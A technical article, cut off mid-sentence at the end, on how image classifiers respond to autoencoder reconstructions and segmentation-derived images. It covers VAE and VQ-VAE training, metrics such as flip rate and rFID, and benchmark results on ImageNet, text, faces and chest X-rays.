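# How classifiers respond to images from autoencoders and segmentation networks, compared with real images

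## How these images are made and how a change in decisions is measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and assigns it a class from a fixed list. Autoencoders and segmentation networks output pictures instead. An autoencoder compresses a photograph into a short code and then rebuilds the photograph from that code. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph, producing a map of where the road, the cyclist and the sky are. Classifiers receive pictures from both sources as test images, as training data, or as compressed copies that replace the originals. A classifier may give different answers on a copy and its original even when a person finds the copy just as good.

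### Classifiers and autoencoders

Given an image $x$, a classifier computes one score per class, and its last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities $p(k \mid x)$ that add up to one. The predicted class $\hat y(x)$ is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match human labels on a large set of photographs, very often ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. This does not guarantee how the network will respond to images unlike those, and accuracy can fall even on new photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that all 78 standard ImageNet classifiers they plotted were less accurate on ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of the test set, than on the original, although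 people do about equally well on both. Such a difference between training and test images is called distribution shift.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $E$, which maps an image $x$ to a code, and a decoder $D$, which maps the code back to an image. The result, $\hat x = D(E(x))$, is the reconstruction of $x$. The 2025 essay *Generative modelling in latent space* gives a typical example in which an image of 256 × 256 pixels, with three colour values each, becomes a 32 × 32 grid with eight numbers per cell, or one twenty-fourth as many numbers. Most current image generators work on such codes because this takes less computation than working on pixels, and an autoencoder used this way is called a tokenizer. The decoder can also run on a code that did not come from a photograph, in which case its output is a generated image and there is no original to compare it to.

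The variational autoencoder, or VAE, comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a spread for each number in the code. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

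The first term is large when codes drawn for $x$ decode to something close to $x$. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian. This penalty makes it possible to draw a code from the prior and decode it into a plausible image. But the divergence is zero only when the encoder outputs the prior for every image, and the code then carries no information about the image. Reducing the divergence therefore tends to make reconstruction worse.

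This may not matter much today. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, developers almost always scale the divergence term down by several orders of magnitude because it ruins the reconstructions at full strength, and the word "variational" is now largely historical. Modern VAEs lose information mainly because the code is small and the networks can fit only a limited amount into it.

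The VQ-VAE puts a harder limit on the code. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, gave the autoencoder a codebook, a learned list of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The encoder outputs a grid of vectors, and the nearest codebook entry replaces each of them:

$$z_q(x) = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \|E(x) - e_j\|_2 .$$

The decoder receives only the index $k$ and uses it to look up the vector. With 512 entries, each index takes nine bits, so a 32 × 32 grid takes 9,216 bits. The 128 × 128 image it encodes takes 393,216 bits, about 42.6 times as many. Two different photographs with the same indices have the same reconstruction.

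The nearest-entry step has no usable gradient, so during training the gradient at the decoder's input is simply copied across to the encoder's output. Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019), in *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, write the loss as

$$\|x - D(e)\|_2^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}[E(x)] - e\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|\mathrm{sg}[e] - E(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that the term in question does not update. The first term asks for a good copy, the second moves codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs, and the third holds the encoder's outputs near the entries already chosen. Their version uses two grids, a coarse one for the overall shape of objects and a finer one for texture and other local detail.

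### Why copies come out blurred or partly invented

The original VQ-VAE minimised squared error, and its inventors called the reconstructions "slightly blurrier" than the photographs. A VAE with a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance minimises squared error too, since the first term of its objective then equals $-\|x-\mu(z)\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, with $\mu(z)$ the decoder's output. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives what follows. If the encoder is fixed, the decoder with the least expected squared error is

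$$\mu^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z],$$

the average of all the images that could have produced the code $z$. Where the code leaves several images possible, the best answer by this standard is a mixture of them.

Suppose, for example, that a code records that a patch contains thin black and white stripes but not which colour comes first, and that both orders are equally common. Let black be 0 and white 1. A decoder that outputs uniform grey has a squared error of 0.25 at every pixel. A decoder that picks one of the two patterns has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so 0.5 on average. The grey output therefore has the lower average error, even though no photograph had grey there.

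Fine detail also contributes little to the sum. In natural photographs, as *Generative modelling in latent space* points out, the power at a given spatial frequency falls roughly with the square of that frequency, so an autoencoder can reproduce the coarse content, lose the texture and still score well. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), a VAE copied clean images at a PSNR of 27.59 decibels and heavily blurred ones at 37.01. PSNR is a logarithmic scale of squared error on which higher is closer and ten decibels mean a factor of ten. The error was nearly nine times as large on the clean images because the blurred ones had little fine detail left to lose.

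Developers therefore add two more losses, both of which *VIVAT* (2025) lists as standard for a modern VAE. A perceptual loss feeds the original and the copy through a frozen, pretrained network and penalises differences between their internal features. An adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell copies from real images while the autoencoder learns to produce copies that the discriminator mistakes for real images. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020) added both losses to the VQ-VAE to keep image quality acceptable at higher compression. The frozen network is often an image classifier, such as VGG, an older ImageNet model that *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) gives as an example. An autoencoder trained this way has partly learned to preserve the features that one classifier responds to, which should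 reduce the effect of its copies on similar classifiers.

In the striped patch, the adversarial loss favours stripes over grey because stripes look real in either order. The autoencoder therefore picks an order, which is wrong half the time, and it makes similar errors in fur, grass and foliage. *Generative modelling in latent space* suggests comparing an original with its reconstruction from an adversarially trained autoencoder. The two often look identical side by side, but laying one over the other and flipping back and forth shows that the textured areas differ a good deal.

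Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the conflict between accuracy and realism is general. They studied image restoration, where an algorithm must estimate an image from a degraded version, much as a decoder must estimate one from a code. Near the limit of what any algorithm can achieve, it can improve accuracy or realism only by worsening the other, whichever measure of accuracy is used. Their extreme case is an algorithm that outputs random photographs, which look perfectly natural but have nothing to do with the originals. Perfect realism does not require that much error, however. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that when accuracy is measured by squared error and realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance between distributions, perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum error. The stripes example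 reaches that bound, with an error of 0.5 against a minimum of 0.25.

Real autoencoders do not operate at the limit, so they follow the theorems less neatly. *Images are Worth Variable Length of Representations* (2025) reports that a very small adversarial weight improved the look of the copies and their pixel accuracy. At larger weights a dog's fur became visibly sharper, but artefacts appeared and the pixel error rose above that of the model with no adversarial loss. *LTX-Video* (2025) notes that perceptual losses reduce blur at high compression but can introduce false texture. There is also some evidence that they reduce the information in the code. In experiments on faces and small ImageNet pictures, *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) found that the code held less information at the end of training as the weight of the perceptual loss increased. More of a sharper copy may therefore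 come from what the decoder has learned rather than from the original.

### Images from segmentation networks

A segmentation network outputs a label map, a picture made of flat regions in which each colour stands for a class. A classifier can take this map directly as input. The map shows outlines and layout but has no texture, shading or natural colour, so it is unlike the images used to train a classifier on photographs.

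More often, software uses the map to keep the object's pixels and delete the rest, then leaves the background blank or pastes in another one. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), for example, uses the segmentation model SAM3 to produce masks for both generated and ImageNet pictures. A cut-out keeps the object's original pixels, but it adds an artificial edge and removes background that may have been helping the classifier.

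Images synthesised from label maps differ most from the original photographs. The map specifies what belongs where, and the generator fills in every surface. Many such generators work on an autoencoder's codes, so their images also contain the decoder's artefacts. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Tilted Seesaw* that even a generator that models the codes perfectly cannot match the specified layout more closely, on average, than the autoencoder preserves it. If encoding and decoding shift the outline of a car, the outline will also be shifted in the generated image.

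### Measuring a change in decisions

Take $n$ real images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and let $\hat x_i$ be the altered version of $x_i$. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The accuracy drop, in percentage points, is

$$\Delta = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i)=y_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat y(\hat x_i)=y_i]\Big).$$

The flip rate ignores the labels and counts the images whose predicted class changes:

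$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i)\neq \hat y(\hat x_i)].$$

The change in confidence picks up movement that stops short of a flip. With $c_i = \hat y(x_i)$, the class predicted for the real image, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p(c_i\mid \hat x_i) - p(c_i\mid x_i)\big).$$

Drops in accuracy are hard to compare between classifiers, because a classifier that starts out more accurate can lose more points. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted images and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted images, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. They propose using the trend across standard models to predict a model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on the original ones, then comparing that prediction with its actual accuracy.

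Papers on autoencoders mostly report something else, the reconstruction Fréchet Inception distance or rFID. A classifier network called Inception turns every image into a list of features. If $m$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the features over the real images, and $\hat m$ and $\hat S$ those over the reconstructions, then

$$\mathrm{rFID} = \|m-\hat m\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(S+\hat S-2(S\hat S)^{1/2}\big).$$

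rFID compares the originals and the copies as two whole collections, without matching each image to its own copy. If an autoencoder returned a perfect photograph of the wrong dog for every dog, and the two collections matched as wholes, rFID would be zero. Cao and colleagues state this as a proposition, and their measurements include a milder case. The autoencoder RAE has a better rFID than VTP-B (0.77 against 0.98) but a much worse PSNR (18.4 decibels against 23.9). rFID is still useful, since its ranking of 33 variants of recent autoencoders correlated at about 0.9 with how well the copies preserved such things as edges, depth and faces. For PSNR, which compares each image with its own copy, the correlation was above 0.96.

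The same point about pairs applies to decisions. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gets 840 of 1,000 photographs right. After the photographs are reconstructed, it gets 90 of those 840 wrong and 40 right that it had got wrong.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 750 | 90 | 840 |
| Original wrong | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 84% to 79%, while 130 of the 1,000 images change between right and wrong. The flip rate is therefore at least 13%. It may be as high as 25%, since the 120 images that were wrong both times could have moved from one wrong class to another. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), a test of telling real photographs from edited ones, gives general formulas for these changes. If $R$ is the accuracy on originals, $F'$ the accuracy on edited versions and $P$ the share of pairs with both answers correct,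 then $R-P$ is the share lost and $F'-P$ the share gained, here 9% and 4%. Calculating these shares requires measuring $P$, because $R$ and $F'$ alone do not determine it.

Testing the classifier on 1,000 photographs and on reconstructions of 1,000 different photographs would therefore show the 5-point difference in accuracy but not the 130 images whose results changed. The estimate of that difference would also be less reliable, because the second set might contain harder subjects or worse labels. Even if both sets were random draws from the same source, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the paired test, in which the difficulty of each photograph cancels out.

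The original and altered images should differ only in the alteration under study. Cropping and resizing can also change a prediction, so the original must go through the same steps. Pasting can change a prediction too. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), which puts objects on new backgrounds, first compares 800 originals with 800 check images that differ from them only by the paste. It excludes a classifier if its number of correct predictions differs by more than 8 between the two sets. This is a sensible precaution, but it misses changes that cancel out. A classifier would pass if pasting made 60 correct predictions wrong and 55 wrong predictions correct. A flip rate also needs a baseline. Taori and colleagues included sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people but on which classifiers give inconsistent predictions, so some flips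 would occur under almost any small change.

### What can cause a drop

If the 5-point difference is real, the reconstruction may have lost information that the classifier needs, such as the wing pattern that separates two species of butterfly. The decoder works only from the code, so anything the code leaves out is lost, and even an ideal classifier could do no better on the copies than on the originals. Actual classifiers are not ideal, and blur sometimes removes a cue that misled them, which could explain the 40 images gained. Cao and colleagues looked for losses in the code itself by training small networks to recover a photograph's edges directly from it. The edges were hardest to recover from RAE's codes, but the information may still have been there, since a small network can fail to extract it.

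The other possible cause is that the image retains everything the classifier needs but also contains artefacts that were absent from its training photographs, such as a faint repeating grid, smoothed skin, or fur with the wrong grain. Further training on reconstructions could in principle correct this mismatch, but it could not restore lost details such as a wing pattern. The drop in accuracy alone does not distinguish between the two causes.

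The test can also count a correct answer as an error if the copy no longer shows what the original did. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, warn that with neural compression a detail may look flawless and yet mean something different from the original, and they class changes to a symbol as high-impact. If a copy of a handwritten 7 shows a clean 1, a classifier that answers "1" is right about the copy, but the test counts an error. *HalluGen* (2025), working with restored magnetic-resonance scans, found that existing image-quality metrics do not reliably detect invented content. People can correct for this by inspecting the altered images and relabelling them, much as Taori and colleagues used only natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. In the invented example, if reviewers found that 15 of the 90 lost copies no longer showed the labelled object,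 and that no other label had changed, removing those 15 would reduce the drop from 5 points to about 3.6 on the remaining 985 images.

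## The same image before and after an autoencoder

The most direct way to test how an autoencoder affects a classifier's decisions is to run a trained classifier, with its weights fixed, on a set of photographs and then on their reconstructions. Developers of tokenizers have run this test on ImageNet, usually as one check among many. Others have run it with networks for text recognition, face comparison or medical scan segmentation, where performance can drop much more.

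### Accuracy on ImageNet copies

*One-D-Piece* (Miwa, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) presents an autoencoder of the same name that turns a 256 × 256 photograph into a sequence of up to 256 tokens. Each token is an index into a codebook of 4,096 entries and takes 12 bits, so the longest code takes 384 bytes, compared with 196,608 for the raw pixels. Training drops a random number of tokens from the end of the sequence, which teaches the encoder to put the most important information first. A user can then shorten the code by removing tokens from the end, so one autoencoder can make copies of the same photograph that range from rough to fine.

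ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier from 2022, scored 84.1% on the 50,000 original images of the ImageNet validation set. The table gives its score on the copies from three sizes of One-D-Piece, with the rFID in brackets where the paper states it.

| Code length | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens (384 bytes) | 75.9% (1.48) | 77.6% (1.11) | 79.2% (1.08) |
| 128 tokens (192 bytes) | 73.8% (1.96) | 75.6% (1.48) | 77.9% (1.42) |
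| 64 tokens (96 bytes) | 65.9% (3.89) | 69.7% (2.39) | 73.1% (2.10) |
| 32 tokens (48 bytes) | 53.5% (7.36) | 58.6% (4.36) | 62.3% (3.23) |
| 16 tokens (24 bytes) | 37.8% | 44.1% | 50.4% |

Even on the best copies, accuracy is 4.9 points lower than on the originals, which raises the share of wrong answers from 15.9% to 20.8%, or by nearly a third. Chance cannot explain this drop, since its standard error with 50,000 pairs is at most about 0.3 points. The copies were very good by the usual measure, as the large model's rFID of 1.08 was the lowest among the tokenizers that Miwa and colleagues compared.

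Shortening the code does little harm at first. Going from 256 tokens to 128 lowers the score of the large model's copies by 1.3 points, while going from 32 to 16 lowers it by 11.9. This fits another experiment, in which tokens were replaced one at a time with random ones. Replacing the last tokens had almost no effect on the picture, while replacing the first ones affected the whole image, especially the background. With the same 24-byte code, the large model's copies score 12.6 points higher than the small model's, either because its encoder packs more useful information into the code or because its decoder is better at filling in what the code leaves out.

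Many of the new errors on the copies seem to be near misses, in which the correct class is among ConvNeXt's five most probable classes but not first. This happened for 12.8% of the originals and 21.4% of the large model's 16-token copies. ImageNet has many groups of similar classes, such as dog breeds, so a rough copy may often show that there is a dog but not which breed.

The 4.9-point drop might have been larger with another classifier, because One-D-Piece's perceptual loss uses ConvNeXt-Small, which is from the same family of networks as the test classifier.

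It is also unclear what the 79.2% measures. The main text of *One-D-Piece* states that ConvNeXt's outputs served as the ground truth for classification. If so, ConvNeXt gave 79.2% of the copies the same class as their originals, and the flip rate is 20.8%. The right baseline would then be 100%, not 84.1%, because a classifier always agrees with itself on identical images. The accuracy on the copies would be unknown. It could be as low as 63.3%, if every flip spoiled a correct answer, or as high as 95.1%, if flips corrected all of the 15.9% wrong answers and only the remaining 4.9% spoiled correct ones.

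However, according to a note under the results table, the 84.1% is based on the dataset's own labels, and model predictions replaced labels only for tasks that had none. If so, 79.2% is an ordinary accuracy, the drop is 4.9 points, and the flip rate is unknown. The flip rate would be 4.9% if no copy gained a correct answer and every wrong answer stayed the same. It could be as high as 36.7% if no image was misclassified both as an original and as a copy.

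The note is probably right, because the table gives a baseline for classification but leaves it blank for every task that used predictions in place of labels. But the note is not fully reliable, since it lists object detection among the tasks without labels, and the COCO photographs in that test have annotated objects. The rest of this section treats the figures as accuracies.

Paul, Bansal and Goldstein (2026), in *ChannelTok*, ran a similar test on an autoencoder of a different design. Each of its tokens is a channel, a 16 × 16 layer of the code that covers the whole image, and the user can keep the first few channels or all 512. They classified the copies with DINOv2, a network that learned its features from unlabelled images, and its accuracy rose steadily with the number of tokens. ChannelTok's perceptual loss uses VGG, so this rise is unlikely to come from a similarity between the loss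 network and the classifier. The effect of code length also does not seem to be limited to ConvNeXt.

Paul and colleagues point out that rFID improved from 12.60 at 64 tokens to 2.92 at 512 as accuracy rose, and conclude that the copies' appearance and meaning improve together. This is weak evidence that rFID predicts accuracy, because a longer code would improve almost any measure of quality along with accuracy.

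### Whether rFID predicts the loss

The One-D-Piece figures are a slightly harder test of whether rFID tracks accuracy, because three models of different sizes reach similar rFIDs with different code lengths. Within this one family, rFID is a good guide to accuracy. Sorting the twelve settings that have both numbers by rFID gives almost the same order as sorting them by accuracy. Apart from a tie at an rFID of 1.48, only two neighbouring pairs change places. In one, the large model at 32 tokens has a better rFID than the small model at 64 (3.23 against 3.89) but a lower accuracy (62.3% against 65.9%).

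rFID is a much worse guide to classifier accuracy across different kinds of copy. Miwa and colleagues also tested WebP, an ordinary image format that uses no neural network, at its lowest quality setting. The files averaged 1,964 bytes and had an rFID of 31.98, about ten times that of the large model's 32-token copies. ConvNeXt still classified the WebP images more accurately, at 66.4% against 62.3%. WebP visibly damages a picture but roughly preserves its layout, whereas a decoder given only 48 bytes has to fill in much of the picture with convincing but invented detail.

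Squared error would have been misleading in the opposite direction. The large model's 256-token copies had about five times the squared error of the WebP images (a PSNR of 19.04 decibels, compared with 26.18), but ConvNeXt scored 12.8 points higher on the 256-token copies.

The more a decoder can invent, the less its rFID depends on how closely the copies match the originals. In the *ChannelTok* comparison, FlexTok, which uses a generative model as its decoder, had an rFID between 2.83 and 3.81 at every code length. Its PSNR rose from 14.2 decibels at 32 tokens to 19.2 at 256, so the squared error fell to about a third. At 32 tokens, its PSNR was the lowest of the six autoencoders. Its copies must have looked like photographs at every length, but at short lengths they matched the originals only loosely.

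rFID values are also hard to compare between papers. Paul and colleagues report an rFID of 7.61 for One-D-Piece at 256 tokens, compared with 1.08 from Miwa and colleagues, and do not explain the difference. The two PSNR figures, 18.80 and 19.04, are close, so the copies were probably similar. Differences in image preparation, numerical precision or the software that computes rFID could explain at least part of the gap. A rule such as "an rFID below 2 is safe" would be meaningless without a fixed procedure for measuring rFID.

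Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability*, tested directly whether rFID predicts task performance. They passed satellite images, chest X-rays and photographs of text through eight autoencoders and ran a fixed task model on the results. The tasks were segmentation for the satellite images and X-rays, and reading for the text. None of these is whole-image classification, but the logic of the test is the same. A low rFID is supposed to be good, so if rFID were a good predictor, its correlation with the task score would be close to −1.

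| | Satellite images | Chest X-rays | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on originals | 89.5 | 76.5 | 92.5 |
| Best score on copies | 88.7 | 74.9 | 91.9 |
| Worst score on copies | 75.9 | 59.3 | 76.0 |
| Correlation of rFID with score | 0.48 | −0.18 | 0.62 |

In two of the three fields the correlation has the wrong sign, so autoencoders with a worse rFID tended to do better. On text, for example, the autoencoder RAE had the best rFID (131.5) but the lowest reading accuracy. On satellite images CompTok, the autoencoder that Zhao and colleagues propose, had the worst rFID (168.1) and the highest score.

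In this test, rFID gave no useful help in choosing an autoencoder for the three tasks. That is compatible with the high correlations that Cao and colleagues found for edges, depth and faces. The test does not show that a high rFID is desirable, though. With only eight autoencoders, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none in this test does. The rFID values are also suspect. They lie between 131 and 175, although most of the same autoencoders score below 8 on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues used only part of each test set, and rFID tends to be too high when there are few images. The Inception network used to compute rFID was also trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays.

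Zhao and colleagues propose two other measures. For average information gain, they start from a random code and adjust it by gradient descent, over 100 steps, until the decoder's output approaches a given photograph. If $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the mean squared error after step $t$ and $N$ the number of pixels, the gain at that step, in bits, is

$$\Delta I_t = \frac{N}{2}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_t}{\mathrm{MSE}_{t+1}},$$

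and the measure is the average over steps and photographs. It is low when the decoder hardly responds to changes in its code. The other measure, mode connectivity, takes the codes of two similar images, decodes the points on the line between them, and checks whether the pictures along the way stay realistic. A score near 1 means that they do.

Average information gain correlated with the task scores at 0.91 to 0.93 and mode connectivity at 0.86 to 0.94. These correlations are high, but CompTok is trained to raise both measures, and eight autoencoders is a small sample. Part of the correlation comes from a difference between two groups. The four autoencoders that arrange their tokens in a grid have connectivity scores of 0.49 to 0.54 and text accuracy of 76% to 80%. The four that use a sequence have connectivity scores of 0.65 or 0.66 and text accuracy of 86% to 92%. Among the sequence autoencoders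 alone, connectivity doesn't predict text accuracy, since CompTok is much more accurate than the others but its connectivity, 0.65, is no higher. Average information gain does rank those four correctly.

An older experiment had a similar result. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) studied what a classifier keeps of an image at a given layer. They trained a decoder, ClaDec, to reconstruct photographs from that layer's activations. For comparison, they trained an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder was trained only for reconstruction. They then trained a new classifier on each set of copies. The ordinary autoencoder's copies were closer to the originals, but the classifier trained on ClaDec's copies did better.

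The likely reason is that a classifier's inner layers have already discarded much of the information unrelated to the class, so the code the decoder receives is mostly class information. But the new classifiers were trained on the copies and could adapt to any blur or false texture in them, so their accuracy measures how much class information was still available, not how a classifier trained on real photographs would react.

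ClaDec also has a version in which the decoder minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(C(\hat x),y\big),$$

where $C$ is the original classifier, $y$ the true class and $\alpha$ a weight between 0 and 1. With a large $\alpha$ the decoder learns to output whatever leads $C$ to the right class. High accuracy from $C$ on such copies would be almost guaranteed, and it would be little evidence that they resemble the photographs. One-D-Piece's use of a ConvNeXt network in its perceptual loss is a much weaker form of the same problem.

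### Text, faces and scans

An ImageNet label usually describes something that fills a good part of the picture. Tasks that depend on smaller things suffer more, as the One-D-Piece results suggest. Miwa and colleagues ran the object detector YOLO11x on COCO photographs and their autoencoded copies, then scored the detections on the copies against those on the originals, where identical detections would score 1. The large model's copies scored 0.305 at 256 tokens, the setting at which ConvNeXt lost only 4.9 points on ImageNet. The detector has to find every object, including small ones, and the strictest parts of the score require its boxes to match very closely.

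Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of size systematically in *TokBench*. For text, they collected 6,000 images containing 76,126 words, from street signs to receipts, and kept only words that the recognition network PARSeq read correctly in the original. A word in a copy counts as correct only if PARSeq reads every character as before, including capitals. Since PARSeq read every word correctly in the original, 100% minus the percentage of correct words in the copies is a flip rate, which the ImageNet tests do not provide.

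Some of those flips come from resizing. The procedure shrinks each image to a fixed resolution before encoding and enlarges it afterwards, so Wu and colleagues also scored images they had resized but not encoded. The table shows the percentage of words still read correctly. Small words have characters about 5 to 8 pixels across at a resolution of 256, and 5 to 10 at 1,024. Large words have characters more than 10 pixels across at 256, and more than 20 at 1,024.

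| Autoencoder | Small words, 256 | Large words, 256 | Small words, 1,024 | Large words, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 86.1 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50.7 | 94.9 | 83.7 | 98.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36.3 | 92.7 | 74.9 | 98.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.9 | 70.9 | 31.4 | 96.3 |
| UniTok | 13.5 | 77.4 | 26.9 | 74.3 |
| LlamaGen (16 × 16 grid at 256) | 0.2 | 12.3 | 3.3 | 67.6 |
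| VQGAN | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 41.5 |

The autoencoder of FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from 2024, did best. At 256 pixels, it lowered scores by 35.4 points on small words and 3.5 on large ones, beyond the effect of resizing. At 1,024 pixels, the drops were 11.4 and 0.6 points. The 2023 autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL lost almost all small words at 256 pixels and kept nearly all large words at 1,024. Saying that an autoencoder "preserves text" therefore means little without giving the size of the letters. The results for the two resolutions do not cover the same words because the size limits change with the resolution, so the difference between them does not measure the gain for any particular word.

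VQGAN, the autoencoder from *Taming Transformers*, made nearly all text unreadable at 256 pixels, with the share of readable words falling from 76% to 1%, averaged over the three size classes. Its rFID over the whole TokBench collection reflected little of this loss. It was 12.63, compared with 6.42 for FLUX.1-dev and 5.39 for resizing alone. rFID is computed from Inception's features, which describe the image as a whole and change very little when a few words become unreadable.

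A single quality score cannot rank autoencoders for every task. At 256 pixels, UniTok preserved 44.6% of words on average, compared with 37.0% for VA-VAE, another recent autoencoder. VA-VAE was clearly better on faces and also had the better rFID, so anyone choosing by rFID would have picked the worse autoencoder for text.

The reason words disappear is easier to establish than the reason ImageNet classes do. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of a VQGAN, one that reduces each side of the image by a factor of 16 and one that reduces it by a factor of 8, which gives four times as many tokens. When trained on ImageNet, the coarser version preserved 3.0% of words and the finer one 26.0%. Adding 230,000 text-rich images to the training data raised these figures only to 3.9% and 27.5%. This suggests that words were lost mainly because the code was too small to capture the letters, not because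 the autoencoder had seen too little text. The experiment does not show how much a text recogniser could regain by training on the copies, a question that fine-tuning experiments with VQ-VAE-2 address for object classes.

Wu and colleagues compared the features that a recognition network computes for 17,700 faces before and after reconstruction. A similarity of 1 means no change. At 256 pixels, resizing alone gave 0.85 for small faces, roughly 26 to 51 pixels across, and 0.98 for large ones. FLUX.1-dev gave 0.52 and 0.95 for small and large faces respectively, Stable Diffusion XL 0.18 and 0.69, and VQGAN 0.05 and 0.17. A face-recognition system accepts a match when the similarity is above a threshold, so the number of people it would fail to match depends on the threshold its operator chooses. With a similarity of 0.05, it would treat the copy as a different person at almost any usable threshold.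 The similarity doesn't measure whether a human viewer would notice the change.

The same pattern appears in video. The autoencoder of HunyuanVideo, a video generator, preserved 26.9% of small words in 256-pixel video, while resizing alone preserved 76.1%. Similarity for small faces was 0.60 with the autoencoder and 0.81 with resizing alone. Wu and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder preserves faces better than words because the training videos contained so many faces. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and faces may be easier to rebuild because they have a standard arrangement that a decoder can learn, whereas a word can be any sequence of letters.

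Most of the weak performers in these tests are discrete autoencoders, which store codebook indices, while FLUX.1-dev and the Stable Diffusion models store continuous numbers. *VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types on general reconstruction, fine detail and text, and also found that continuous VAEs preserve more. The revised version of October 2026 keeps this finding. UniTok, a discrete autoencoder that uses several codebooks at once, is an exception, since it preserved more text than Stable Diffusion XL at 256 pixels. How much information the code can hold probably matters more than whether it is discrete.

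In medical images, a tiny detail can decide a diagnosis. In the X-ray test by Zhao and colleagues, a fixed segmentation model scored 76.5 on the original scans, 74.9 on CompTok's copies, 71.6 on FlexTok's and 62.3 on those from Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder. The loss therefore ranged from 1.6 to 14.2 points, depending on the autoencoder. The score measures how well the model's regions overlap with the correct ones, not how well it finds disease. A copy could keep the outline of a lung but lose a small nodule inside it, and the overlap would hardly change. Standard quality metrics may also miss such a change, as *HalluGen* found. It is not entirely clear which scans Zhao and colleagues used, because their paper names the collection ChestX-ray14 but cites the publication for another one, CheXpert.

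### Flips, classes and other classifiers

Neither *One-D-Piece* nor *ChannelTok* breaks down its loss of ImageNet accuracy by class, but the loss is probably uneven across the 1,000 classes, because some need many more tokens than others. *ChannelTok* reports how many tokens each class needs, on average, before the model's copies come within a fixed distance of the originals on LPIPS, which compares images using a network's internal features. The average over all classes was about 200 tokens. Airships, parachutes and nematodes needed only 56 to 87, while coral fungus, toyshops, rotisseries and rickshaws needed 392 to 494.

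So at a fixed code length, an autoencoder's copy of a toyshop will differ more from the original than its copy of an airship. Classification accuracy may not follow the same pattern. A classifier might recognise a toyshop from its general clutter, which survives heavy damage, but need fine detail to tell apart two birds photographed against a plain sky. An average drop of 4.9 points could mean a drop of about five points in every class, or almost no drop in most classes and twenty points or more in a few groups of similar species. Someone who wants to identify birds would only care about the drop for those species.

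The validation set has 50 images per class, too few to measure the drop reliably for a single class. If the classifier's answers changed from right to wrong on 9% of the copies and from wrong to right on 4%, as in the hypothetical example of the previous section, the drop would be 5 points, with a standard error of about 5 points for a single class. A ranking of individual classes would therefore be mostly noise. For a group of 50 similar classes, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, so the existing images would be enough if classes were sorted into groups in advance, for example by the number of tokens they need.

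Studies should test the same copies with more than one classifier. ConvNeXt classified the One-D-Piece copies and DINOv2 classified the ChannelTok copies, so a difference between the two sets of results could come from the classifier or the autoencoder. Running both classifiers on both sets would separate these effects and show whether One-D-Piece benefits from having a ConvNeXt network in its training loss. Studies should also record which images change class. If the same photographs changed class for every classifier, the copies probably lost information that all the classifiers rely on. If the photographs differed between classifiers, the more likely cause would be each classifier's own sensitivity to artefacts.

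## Experiments that separate lost information from unfamiliar artefacts

Retraining can partly show whether a drop in accuracy on reconstructions comes from lost information or from unfamiliar artefacts. The experimenter runs the training photographs through the autoencoder, fine-tunes the classifier on the copies with the old labels, and tests it on copies of the test photographs. If its accuracy is $a_0$ on the originals, $a_1$ on the copies before fine-tuning and $a_2$ on the copies afterwards, the share of the drop that fine-tuning recovers is

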